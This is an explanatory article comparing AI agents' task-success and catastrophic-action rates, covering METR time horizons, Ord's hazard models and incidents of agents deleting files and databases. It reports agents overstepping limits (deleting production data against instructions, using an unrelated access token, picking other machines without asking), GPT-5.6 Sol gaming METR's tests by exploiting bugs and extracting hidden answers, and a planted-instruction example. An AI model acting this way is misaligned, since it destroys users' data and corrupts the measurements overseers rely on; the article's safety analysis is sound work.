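# Task success and catastrophic actions in AI agents: two failure rates, how they are measured, and which one limits unsupervised use

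## Two ways an AI agent can fail

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by using software tools over many steps. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program picks out text in an agreed format, such as a shell command, a database query or a click on a web page, executes it, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. Each of these exchanges is a tool call, and a task may take five or several hundred. A run is one attempt at one task, from the user's instruction until the agent stops. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) distinguishes tool-using agents from assistants that only give advice or write content, because agents plan sequences of actions and alter their digital or physical surroundings. An agent's wrong command has often taken effect before anyone reads it, while a wrong answer in a chat has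 no effect until somebody acts on it.

An agent can fail by leaving its task undone or by doing severe damage, and it can do severe damage even when it completes the task. For example, an agent might move a company's customer records to a new database exactly as requested, then delete a folder of files that had no other copy while cleaning up. Most evaluations of agents report the average rate of task success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file.

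### Two rates

The task-success rate, *s*, is the share of runs in which the agent does what the user asked. The catastrophic-action rate, *c*, is the share of runs that contain at least one action whose harm exceeds a severity threshold chosen in advance. Every run therefore falls into one of four cells, shown here with the database migration as the task.

| | No severe harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
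| **Task done** | The records arrive and nothing else changes. | The records arrive, and the agent then deletes the user's only copy of some unrelated files. |
| **Task not done** | The import fails on a date format; the agent stops and reports the error. | The agent empties the old database first, and then the import fails. |

The top row adds up to *s* and the right-hand column to *c*. These totals don't determine each other, so an agent that finishes 99% of its tasks could arithmetically have any catastrophic-action rate from zero to one. The simplest example is an agent that never issues a command. It would rank first on *c* alone because it harms nothing (*c* = 0), even though it finishes no tasks (*s* = 0).

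Engineers often state rates like these in nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. For a success rate *p*, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 95% is about 1.3 nines.

| Success rate | Nines | One failure in | At 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 runs | 100 failures a day |
| 99% | 2 | 100 runs | 10 a day |
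| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 runs | 1 a day |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 runs | 1 every 10 days |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 runs | 1 every 100 days |

The same scale works for catastrophic actions. An agent with *c* = 0.01% avoids them in 99.99% of its runs, so it has four nines on this measure, though it may have just one nine of task success.

### The "march of nines"

AI researchers were talking about nines before the idea had a slogan. In the 2025 podcast interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel reminded the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that a year earlier Douglas had blamed the limits of agents on missing "extra nines of reliability". Douglas had changed his mind, and now thought agents were more likely limited by a lack of context and by trouble with changes that span many files. His colleague Trenton Bricken still thought the missing nines were the problem. Both men were discussing *s*,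 the chance that an agent gets through a longer piece of work.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, described progress in such systems as a "march of nines" in an interview that Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". If the second nine takes a year, an agent that starts at 90% would by this rule need four years to reach 99.999%. Karpathy presented the rule as a lesson from one long project and gave no data for it. He estimated that five years at Tesla had covered "maybe three nines or two nines" and said that he did not know the exact figure.

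His argument also switches from one rate to the other. "Works 90% of the time" describes *s*, but he justified the later nines by the harm a bad failure can do, which concerns *c*. His examples were an injury on the road and, in software, the leak of hundreds of millions of Social Security numbers. He exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which mistakes matter little. In driving, the two rates are fairly closely related, because much of driving well is not hitting things. They can be much less closely related for an agent that migrates databases. If most of its failed runs are harmless, a developer can add a nine of task success by fixing harmless failures without changing the catastrophic-action rate.

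Karpathy's definition of "agent" was also more demanding. He meant a system that one could treat almost like an employee or an intern. Willison (2025) noted that he preferred a different definition. Both failure rates apply even to a model that calls tools in a loop, which is a much lower bar.

### Reliability and safety

Safety engineers encountered the same confusion long before language models existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. She gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

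The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its landing legs and software both met their specifications. The legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for such legs. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its requirements prescribed, and shut off the engines too early. Human operators, on the other hand, have prevented accidents by departing from procedures that turned out to be unsafe in the circumstances, which made them unreliable but safe. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

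Her examples rely on a distinction between requirements and constraints. A requirement comes from the purpose of a system, such as making chemicals. A constraint, such as not poisoning the neighbours, limits the acceptable ways of serving that purpose. For an agent, *s* is how often it meets the requirement, and *c* is how often it does grave harm along the way, whether or not anyone wrote the constraint down. Replit's coding assistant violated a written constraint when it deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

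The surest way to satisfy a constraint is not to run the system at all. Leveson's example is a nuclear bomb, which cannot go off by accident if nobody builds it. She observes that once a bomb exists, the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to detonate when its owners need it to. Agents face a milder version of this trade-off. A rule that the agent must stop and ask before it deletes anything should lower *c*, but it will also leave tasks unfinished whenever nobody is there to answer.

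*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes much the same distinction for computer systems. It defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list illustrated the difference with invented numbers in the thread *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*. One program meets its specification 99% of the time and kills an average of 0.2 people per run. Another, less reliable but safer, works 80% of the time and never harms anything.

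Rabanser and colleagues use the terms differently from Leveson. They treat safety as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. But they leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that an average would hide, so they too keep the two quantities separate.

A strict success rate would count catastrophic runs as failures, but it is of little use for finding them. An agent's specification is often a single sentence that leaves most of the constraints unstated. A user who asks for the records in a new database surely also wants everything else left intact, so an agent that wipes a folder has not done what the user asked. But take an agent with *s* = 90% and *c* = 0.01%. Counting every catastrophic run as a failure lowers its success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, to 89.99%. On a benchmark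 of 500 tasks, a single task is worth 0.2 percentage points, twenty times that difference.

### A threshold and a unit

The catastrophic-action rate can't be measured until someone defines how much harm counts as catastrophic. Avižienis and colleagues suggest comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor if the harm is similar in size to that benefit, and catastrophic if it is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. For a run that saves its user $50 of labour, a threshold two orders of magnitude higher would be $5,000. Avižienis and colleagues leave the number of severity levels, their definitions and their acceptable probabilities to each application.

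This choice can change *c* more than years of engineering can. Suppose a firm's logs of 10,000 runs contain 200 with some unwanted change, 20 with a loss above $5,000 and 2 with a loss above $500,000. Then *c* is 2%, 0.2% or 0.02%, depending on the threshold, and a developer who chooses the last threshold instead of the first can report a rate 100 times lower without changing the agent. Severity scales involve the same kind of choice. Rabanser and colleagues give low, medium and high violations the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so one high violation counts as much as four low ones, which is far less than a difference of "orders of magnitude".

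An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effect with the means at hand and an acceptable amount of time and money. The means matter because the effect of a delete command can be undone in a few minutes if there is an hour-old backup, but the same command may destroy a business if there is no backup. An irreversible action isn't necessarily catastrophic. For example, an agent cannot unsend a dull email, but the email does no harm. A six-hour outage of a hospital's records system, on the other hand, may be a catastrophe even if the hospital can restore the system.

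Damage also depends on the surroundings in other ways. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall, where the same gun is just as reliable but less safe. So *c* is a property of an agent together with its tools, permissions and data, and a figure for the model alone would mean little. Pan and colleagues accordingly hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that changing the prompt, model, tool or policy can make the evidence out of date.

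A rate also needs a unit. Suppose an agent has *c* = 1 in 10,000 runs, and each run lasts half an hour and makes 50 tool calls. If a bad run contains one catastrophic action, the rate is 1 in 500,000 per action, which is between five and six nines. Per hour of operation, it is 1 in 5,000. A user who starts ten runs on each of 250 working days starts 2,500 a year and should expect 0.25 catastrophic runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. A firm with a thousand such users should expect 250 catastrophic runs a year, or one every working day, even though a seller could truthfully advertise the same agent's rate as 1 in 500,000 actions.

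Patel encountered this problem in his conversation with Karpathy. He said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles or every seven years. The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, far more than most motorists do. Patel saw that for a coding agent, the seven years would have to be years' worth of output, because an agent writes code constantly. If it produces in a day what takes a programmer a month, it gets through seven years of work in 84 days. Breaking an important system once in seven years might sound acceptable, but this agent would do it about every 84 days.

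Pan and colleagues write that calculating a failure rate for AI systems in the field requires dividing the number of failures by a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls, but that operators rarely record exposure.

### What the two rates leave open

The two failure rates may not fall together as models improve. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, which would lower both *c* and the rate of unfinished tasks. But it also gets further into each task, and people give it wider permissions, so it has more chances to do harm. The definitions alone don't determine which effect is larger.

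It may be hard to estimate *c* before harm occurs. If an agent avoids catastrophe in 99.99% of runs (four nines), 10,000 test runs would produce one catastrophe on average, and quite possibly none. In her column, Leveson objects to such estimates in general. She writes that in hundreds of accident reports over forty years, virtually every system had a probabilistic risk assessment according to which the accident would not happen. Most of these assessments covered only random hardware failures and assumed that the failures were independent. Her objection applies more to careless estimates than to estimation itself, but anyone who estimates *c* has to answer it.

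Either rate may limit unsupervised use, in which an agent's actions take effect without a human checking them first. Users can tolerate a fairly low *s* if they notice when a run fails and only need to try again. Trying again does not help if the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. But people may never trust an agent that fails at half its tasks to work unsupervised, even if it does no harm.

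## How errors accumulate over a long run

Every step of a long task gives an agent another chance to go wrong. If each step (here, one tool call) goes wrong with probability *e*, regardless of what happened before, the agent gets through *n* steps without an error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This is also the success rate if any error ruins the task. With *e* = 1% and *n* = 200, it is about 13%.

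The same arithmetic applies to catastrophic actions. The per-step hazard, *h*, is the probability that the next step is catastrophic, given that no earlier step was. A run of *n* steps avoids catastrophe with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so *c* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For small hazards, *c* is very nearly *n* × *h*. For example, a hazard of one in a million per step gives a *c* of 2 in 10,000 over 200 steps. In practice the hazard varies between steps, because deleting a file is riskier than reading one. Then *c* is close to the sum of the hazards at each step, and a few dangerous steps may account for most of it.

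### Repair

A success rate of 13% is too pessimistic for most agents, because they notice and correct many of their errors. If an agent mistypes a file name, for example, it gets an error message and corrects the name. Let *r* be the share of wrong steps that the agent repairs before the run ends. Only unrepaired errors do lasting damage to the task, so *s* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. If the agent repairs 95% of its errors, one step in 2,000 leaves a lasting error, and *s* rises to about 90%.

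An agent cannot repair an irreversible action, even one it notices at the next step, so the formula for *c* does not include *r*.

| Steps | Errors repaired | Task-success rate (*s*) | Catastrophic-action rate (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 13% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 95% | 90% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 99% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 400 | 95% | 82% | 4 in 10,000 |

Raising the repair rate from 95% to 99.5% cuts the task failure rate by a factor of ten but does not change *c*, the rate of catastrophic actions. Doubling the length of the run increases both failure rates.

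A developer can raise an agent's success score by having it make fewer mistakes or repair more of them, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. In this example, one wrong step in 10,000 is catastrophic. If that fraction stays fixed, an agent that makes half as many mistakes also has half the hazard. An agent that only repairs more of its mistakes completes more tasks but is no safer. It may be slightly less safe, because repairs take steps too. If each of the two mistakes in an average 200-step run takes five steps to repair, the run grows to 210 steps and *c* rises by 5%.

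AI agents have improved at least partly because they recover better from their own mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read transcripts of failed runs by an older GPT-4 agent and by a later model. They found that the later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed.

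### Repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *s*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ and pass^k is *s*ᵏ. An agent with *s* = 90% therefore has a pass@5 of 99.999% but a pass^5 of 59%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues mention as a measure of consistency, is more relevant to a shop whose agent must handle every refund correctly.

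Retries raise the chance of eventual success, but each one is also another chance of catastrophe. Five runs with a *c* of 2 in 10,000 have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least one catastrophe. The risk is smaller if the user stops at the first success. With *s* = 90% and a limit of five tries, the average number of runs is 1.11, so the expected number of catastrophes is 11% higher than for a single run. With *s* = 50%, the average is 1.94, and the expected number nearly doubles. These figures assume that every attempt starts afresh, as it does on a benchmark, but on a real system each retry starts with any changes the earlier ones made.

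The formulas also assume that all tasks are equally hard for the agent, but difficulty varies widely. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed group, its average success rate is 50%, and the formulas would predict a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. The true figures would be 66% and 34%. Retrying a task that the agent never completes doesn't help, and each retry still risks a catastrophe.

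This makes it difficult to calculate *s* from a success rate over repeated attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra model correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports. If the questions were all equally hard, the model would need a success rate of about 91% on single attempts to get this result. If it always got some questions right and the others wrong, its success rate on single attempts would also be 62.5%.

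Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong result when several agents work together, because their failures may not be independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that shared a model often failed together. A second copy of a model, used to check the first, may therefore miss the first copy's errors.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how agents' success declines as tasks get longer. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of its test tasks and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

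The 80% horizons are much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays those for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 22% |
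| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 18% |

Both horizons nonetheless grew at almost the same pace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

These horizons measure how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people and take fewer actions, so human minutes are only a rough stand-in for the number of steps, *n*. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR says that agents do worse on messier work. It does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be very sensitive to broken tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a flawless agent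 would score 99%.

The suite also became too easy. METR released a larger version in January 2026 but acknowledged at the time that it had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating has made the figures even less certain. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

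METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

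Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an agent that finishes week-long tasks on METR's suite may fail at half the three-hour tasks in an office.

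All of these figures are about *s*, so a longer horizon is no evidence of a lower *c*.

### Ord's half-life model

In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that METR's results could be explained simply if an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. The chance of success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

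The model also predicts horizons that METR could not measure. The horizon for a success rate *p* is ln *p* / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine shortens the horizon by another factor of ten. If all horizons double every seven months, as METR's data then suggested, each additional nine at a given task length takes about two years. At the more recent pace of 3.6 months, it would take about one year. Every nine would take the same amount of time, much as in Karpathy's "march of nines", though this applies only to task success.

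The exponential decline alone doesn't imply that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, though Ord thought it suggested this. An agent that repairs 95% of its errors has a hazard twenty times lower than an otherwise identical agent that repairs none, but the hazard is still constant, so its success rate also declines exponentially.

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ). In this curve, λ sets the time scale, and the hazard falls during the task if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. The 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon if the hazard were constant, and 15% if *k* were 0.6. The three models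 in the table above fall between these values, which also suggests that the hazard declines.

OpenAI's research tasks fit this pattern too. If the agents had a constant hazard, a success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimates 35%.

The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated horizon at high reliability. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 137 minutes, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a Weibull curve with an exponent of 0.6 implies seven seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

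But a declining curve can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent then succeeds at 58% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole set, the agent would succeed at 34% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds at 45%, because nearly all its successes at that length come from the easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

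Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves of this kind can never rule out a hazard that rises within a task, and uses repeated runs to learn more. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a comparable two-hour task, so the horizon for two successes in a row should be half the ordinary one, and the horizon for four in a row a quarter. If the hazard declines, both should be shorter still. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the horizon for four successes was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what a declining hazard predicts.

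Zhao's estimates show no clear sign of a declining hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, they suggest a rising hazard. This result is fragile, and in the newer data it disappears if Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed people on. It also depends on assuming that runs of the same task are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued. The data would look the same if longer tasks were harder per minute. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting.

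So nobody can yet extrapolate confidently from 50% success to the 99% or 99.9% that unsupervised work may need. The curves provide even less information about *h*, because METR does not score catastrophic actions. Each additional step can only add to *c*, whether *h* rises or falls during a run.

### From runs to years

The number of catastrophes per year can rise even as the hazard per step falls, if use grows faster than the hazard falls. At a hazard of one in a million per step, a firm that starts 10,000 runs of 200 steps a year should expect two catastrophic runs. If the agent improves enough that the firm gives it three times as many tasks, each twice as long, the expected number at the same hazard rises to twelve. The hazard per step would have to fall sixfold to bring it back to two.

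The number of steps agents take can grow very fast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Spending is only a rough measure of steps, but if steps grew at the same rate, the risk of catastrophe per step would have had to fall by 38% in one month to keep the expected number of catastrophes constant.

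## How agents come to take destructive actions

A destructive action often starts when an agent meets an ordinary obstacle, such as a password that doesn't work, and guesses what it is allowed to do or what a command will affect. The command goes through because the agent has more access than the task needs. Nobody checks the command before it runs, and nobody can undo it afterwards. Some cases skip a stage, but the loss would usually not have happened if any one stage had gone better. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of harmful events and demonstrated attacks, treats agent failures as "system failures", in which a model's behaviour does damage in combination with its credentials, tools and authority.

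In an early case from the registry, in July 2025, the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had repeatedly forbidden changes, but the agent still had enough access to make them.

Most public accounts of destructive actions by agents come from the person who lost the data or the company that sold the agent. They may know the details best, but both have a reason to play down their own role.

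### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was reportedly working in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. According to a reader's comment on Arthur's *How Cursor with Claude Opus Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), the token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, the virtual disks that hold a customer's data. Deleting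 a volume also deleted its backups.

PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe. His own company had also left a powerful token where the agent could access it, though he may not have known how much the token could do.

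### GPT-5.6 Sol

A day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, the model deleted most of the files in the home folder of Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database gives his account. He was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where several sub-agents share the work. During a cleanup task, one of them reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran a command to delete the folder and everything in it, which Shumer did not stop in time.

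`$HOME` is an environment variable (a named value that programs can look up) that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings. To protect those settings during a test, an agent may point `$HOME` at a temporary folder, run the program, and then delete the folder that `$HOME` refers to. But if the new value doesn't carry over to the delete command, for example because the agent runs it in a fresh shell, the command deletes the user's real home folder.

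Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described a mistake of this kind in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). After investigating "a handful of reports", he said the deletions most often happened when the model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by "an honest mistake". The users had typically given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both its sandbox, which confines commands to a limited area, and its auto review, which checks for risky actions and rejects them.

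This doesn't obviously explain every report. A few days after Shumer's loss, developer Bruno Lemos said that Sol had deleted a production database. Hyrax (2026) reports that the database belonged to a side project and that Lemos was also using full-access mode.

Sottiaux said such deletions were extremely rare and promised a detailed post-mortem within days, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. By 20 August, OpenAI had changed Codex. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of press coverage, says Codex now verifies the target of every deletion command before running it. OpenAI had also closed off a way for full-access mode to turn on unintentionally, so some users may not have chosen to run without protection. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex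 File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes the fixes somewhat differently: an instruction not to reuse system variables, stronger automated checks on risky deletions, and additional safety training.

Sol could also do damage with commands that worked as intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that Sol goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user authorized the deletion of remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. OpenAI found the case in a deployment simulation, a test that runs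 a model on traffic resembling real use.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. He later removed the post, and two articles based on it differ on what went wrong.

The developer had asked the agent to repair software that analysed stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that holds no files of its own and points to another folder. These pointed to the developer's live files, so when the agent cleared out the old mirror, its cleanup followed the junctions and deleted files there. In this account, the agent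 did not recognize that the junctions were pointers.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. The cleanup script protected linked folders only at the top level. It removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The deletion also destroyed the project's version history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files.

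### Four causes

Several kinds of mistake can produce the same loss. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting `reports_old`, an outdated copy of the `reports` folder, and the current reports disappear as well.

| Cause | How the current reports disappear |
|---|---|
| Slip of execution | The agent types a stray space, `rm -rf reports _old`, which deletes `reports`. |
| Wrong belief about the environment | The agent deletes `reports_old`, unaware that many entries in `reports` are links to files stored there. |
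| Overreach | The agent deletes `reports_old`, finds the disk still too full and deletes `reports` too. |
| Planted instruction | A text file in `reports_old` tells AI agents to delete `reports`, and the agent complies. |

The damage an agent does is often not enough to identify the cause. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says that he told Codex to delete unnecessary files in his project folder and that it deleted about 700 GB from across his C: drive. Codex could have mistyped a path, been wrong about where the project was, or decided to clean up beyond the project folder.

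The cause in the junction case depends on which article is right. If the agent did not recognize the junctions, it had a wrong belief about the folder. If it knew about them and wrote a faulty protection, it made a slip. The PocketOS incident probably had two causes. Using a token from an unrelated file was overreach, and if the agent thought the volume was a disposable part of staging, it also had a wrong belief.

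The table omits broad permissions and missing checks because they let a mistake do damage but don't cause the mistake. Other classifications count them as causes. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They found that the program around the model contributed to the misuse in 226 of them, often because it had no suitable rule for the operation that caused the harm.

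The model contributed to 168 reports, and the categories overlap. It pursued the wrong objective in 76 reports, expanded the scope of the task in 50, and used a wrong command or path in 27. In one report, a user asked an agent to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. These counts suggest that overreach is much more common than slips. But an AI agent first labeled most of the reports, and although the researchers reviewed the labels, it is hard to tell a wrong objective from a wrong belief based on a user's complaint. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which sorts 199 incidents by root cause, attributes almost equal numbers to overreach (27) and to actions on a wrong target (25).

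The cause of a destructive action affects whether better models will help prevent it. Skill here means how accurately an agent interprets a situation and carries out its plan. Persistence is how long it keeps trying after it meets an obstacle before it stops or asks what to do. Developers want more of both because each raises the task-success rate.

### Slips

Greater skill should reduce slips, because a more skilled agent writes fewer wrong commands. A more persistent agent makes more slips mainly because it takes more steps, though the extra steps may also be unusually risky if they involve resetting or cleaning up after a failed attempt.

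Even strong models make mistakes with severe consequences. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would clean up temporary files left behind by other agents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, and the script correctly flagged Guillemot's home folder as dangerous to delete. But the command that cleaned up after the test used the same variable name as the test, so it deleted the home folder. Guillemot recovered most of his data.

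Before the test, Anthropic's software had automatically switched from the Fable model to the weaker Opus 4.8 because it flagged the script as risky. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have detected the name clash, but a single run can't show whether it would have.

Skill can also make the remaining mistakes more damaging. A weak agent that deletes files one at a time may delete only one before somebody notices, whereas the cleanup in the junction case removed about 540 files a second. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, the latest models are more intelligent but make "more decisive mistakes", as one would expect from agents that can write and run whole scripts.

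### Wrong beliefs

Skill should help an agent correct wrong beliefs when it can check the facts. For example, a competent agent can list a folder's junctions, which link to other folders, before it deletes anything. But it may have no way to discover that a colleague left unsaved work on a virtual machine, or that an apparently unused disk holds the only copy of a database. It may also be unable to see everything its commands do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `make`, a standard command for building software, which can start a long chain of scripts. One of these might corrupt a private key without any sign in the output.

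Persistence can make an agent more careful or less careful. A persistent agent might spend longer looking for virtual machine 1, or it might settle on machine 5 so that it can continue. Training could encourage the guess if it rewards only the finished result, because a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a careful check and takes fewer steps.

### Overreach

A more capable agent won't necessarily overreach less, because it can know how to get around an obstacle without having permission to do so. A less capable agent at PocketOS might have failed to find the token and reported the credential mismatch instead.

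Suppose that in 10,000 runs, agents meet 1,000 obstacles that they can overcome only by doing something unauthorized. A weak agent finds and uses a workaround in 100 of these cases, and a strong one in 500. If one workaround in 100 is catastrophic, the weak agent causes one catastrophe and the strong agent five. To cause no more catastrophes than the weak agent, the strong one would have to reduce its rate to one in 500 workarounds. It might do this through better judgment or by stopping to ask more often.

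According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 may look for alternatives and take destructive actions instead of asking. OpenAI also says that this gets worse when the system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts before the user's request, tells the model to be especially persistent.

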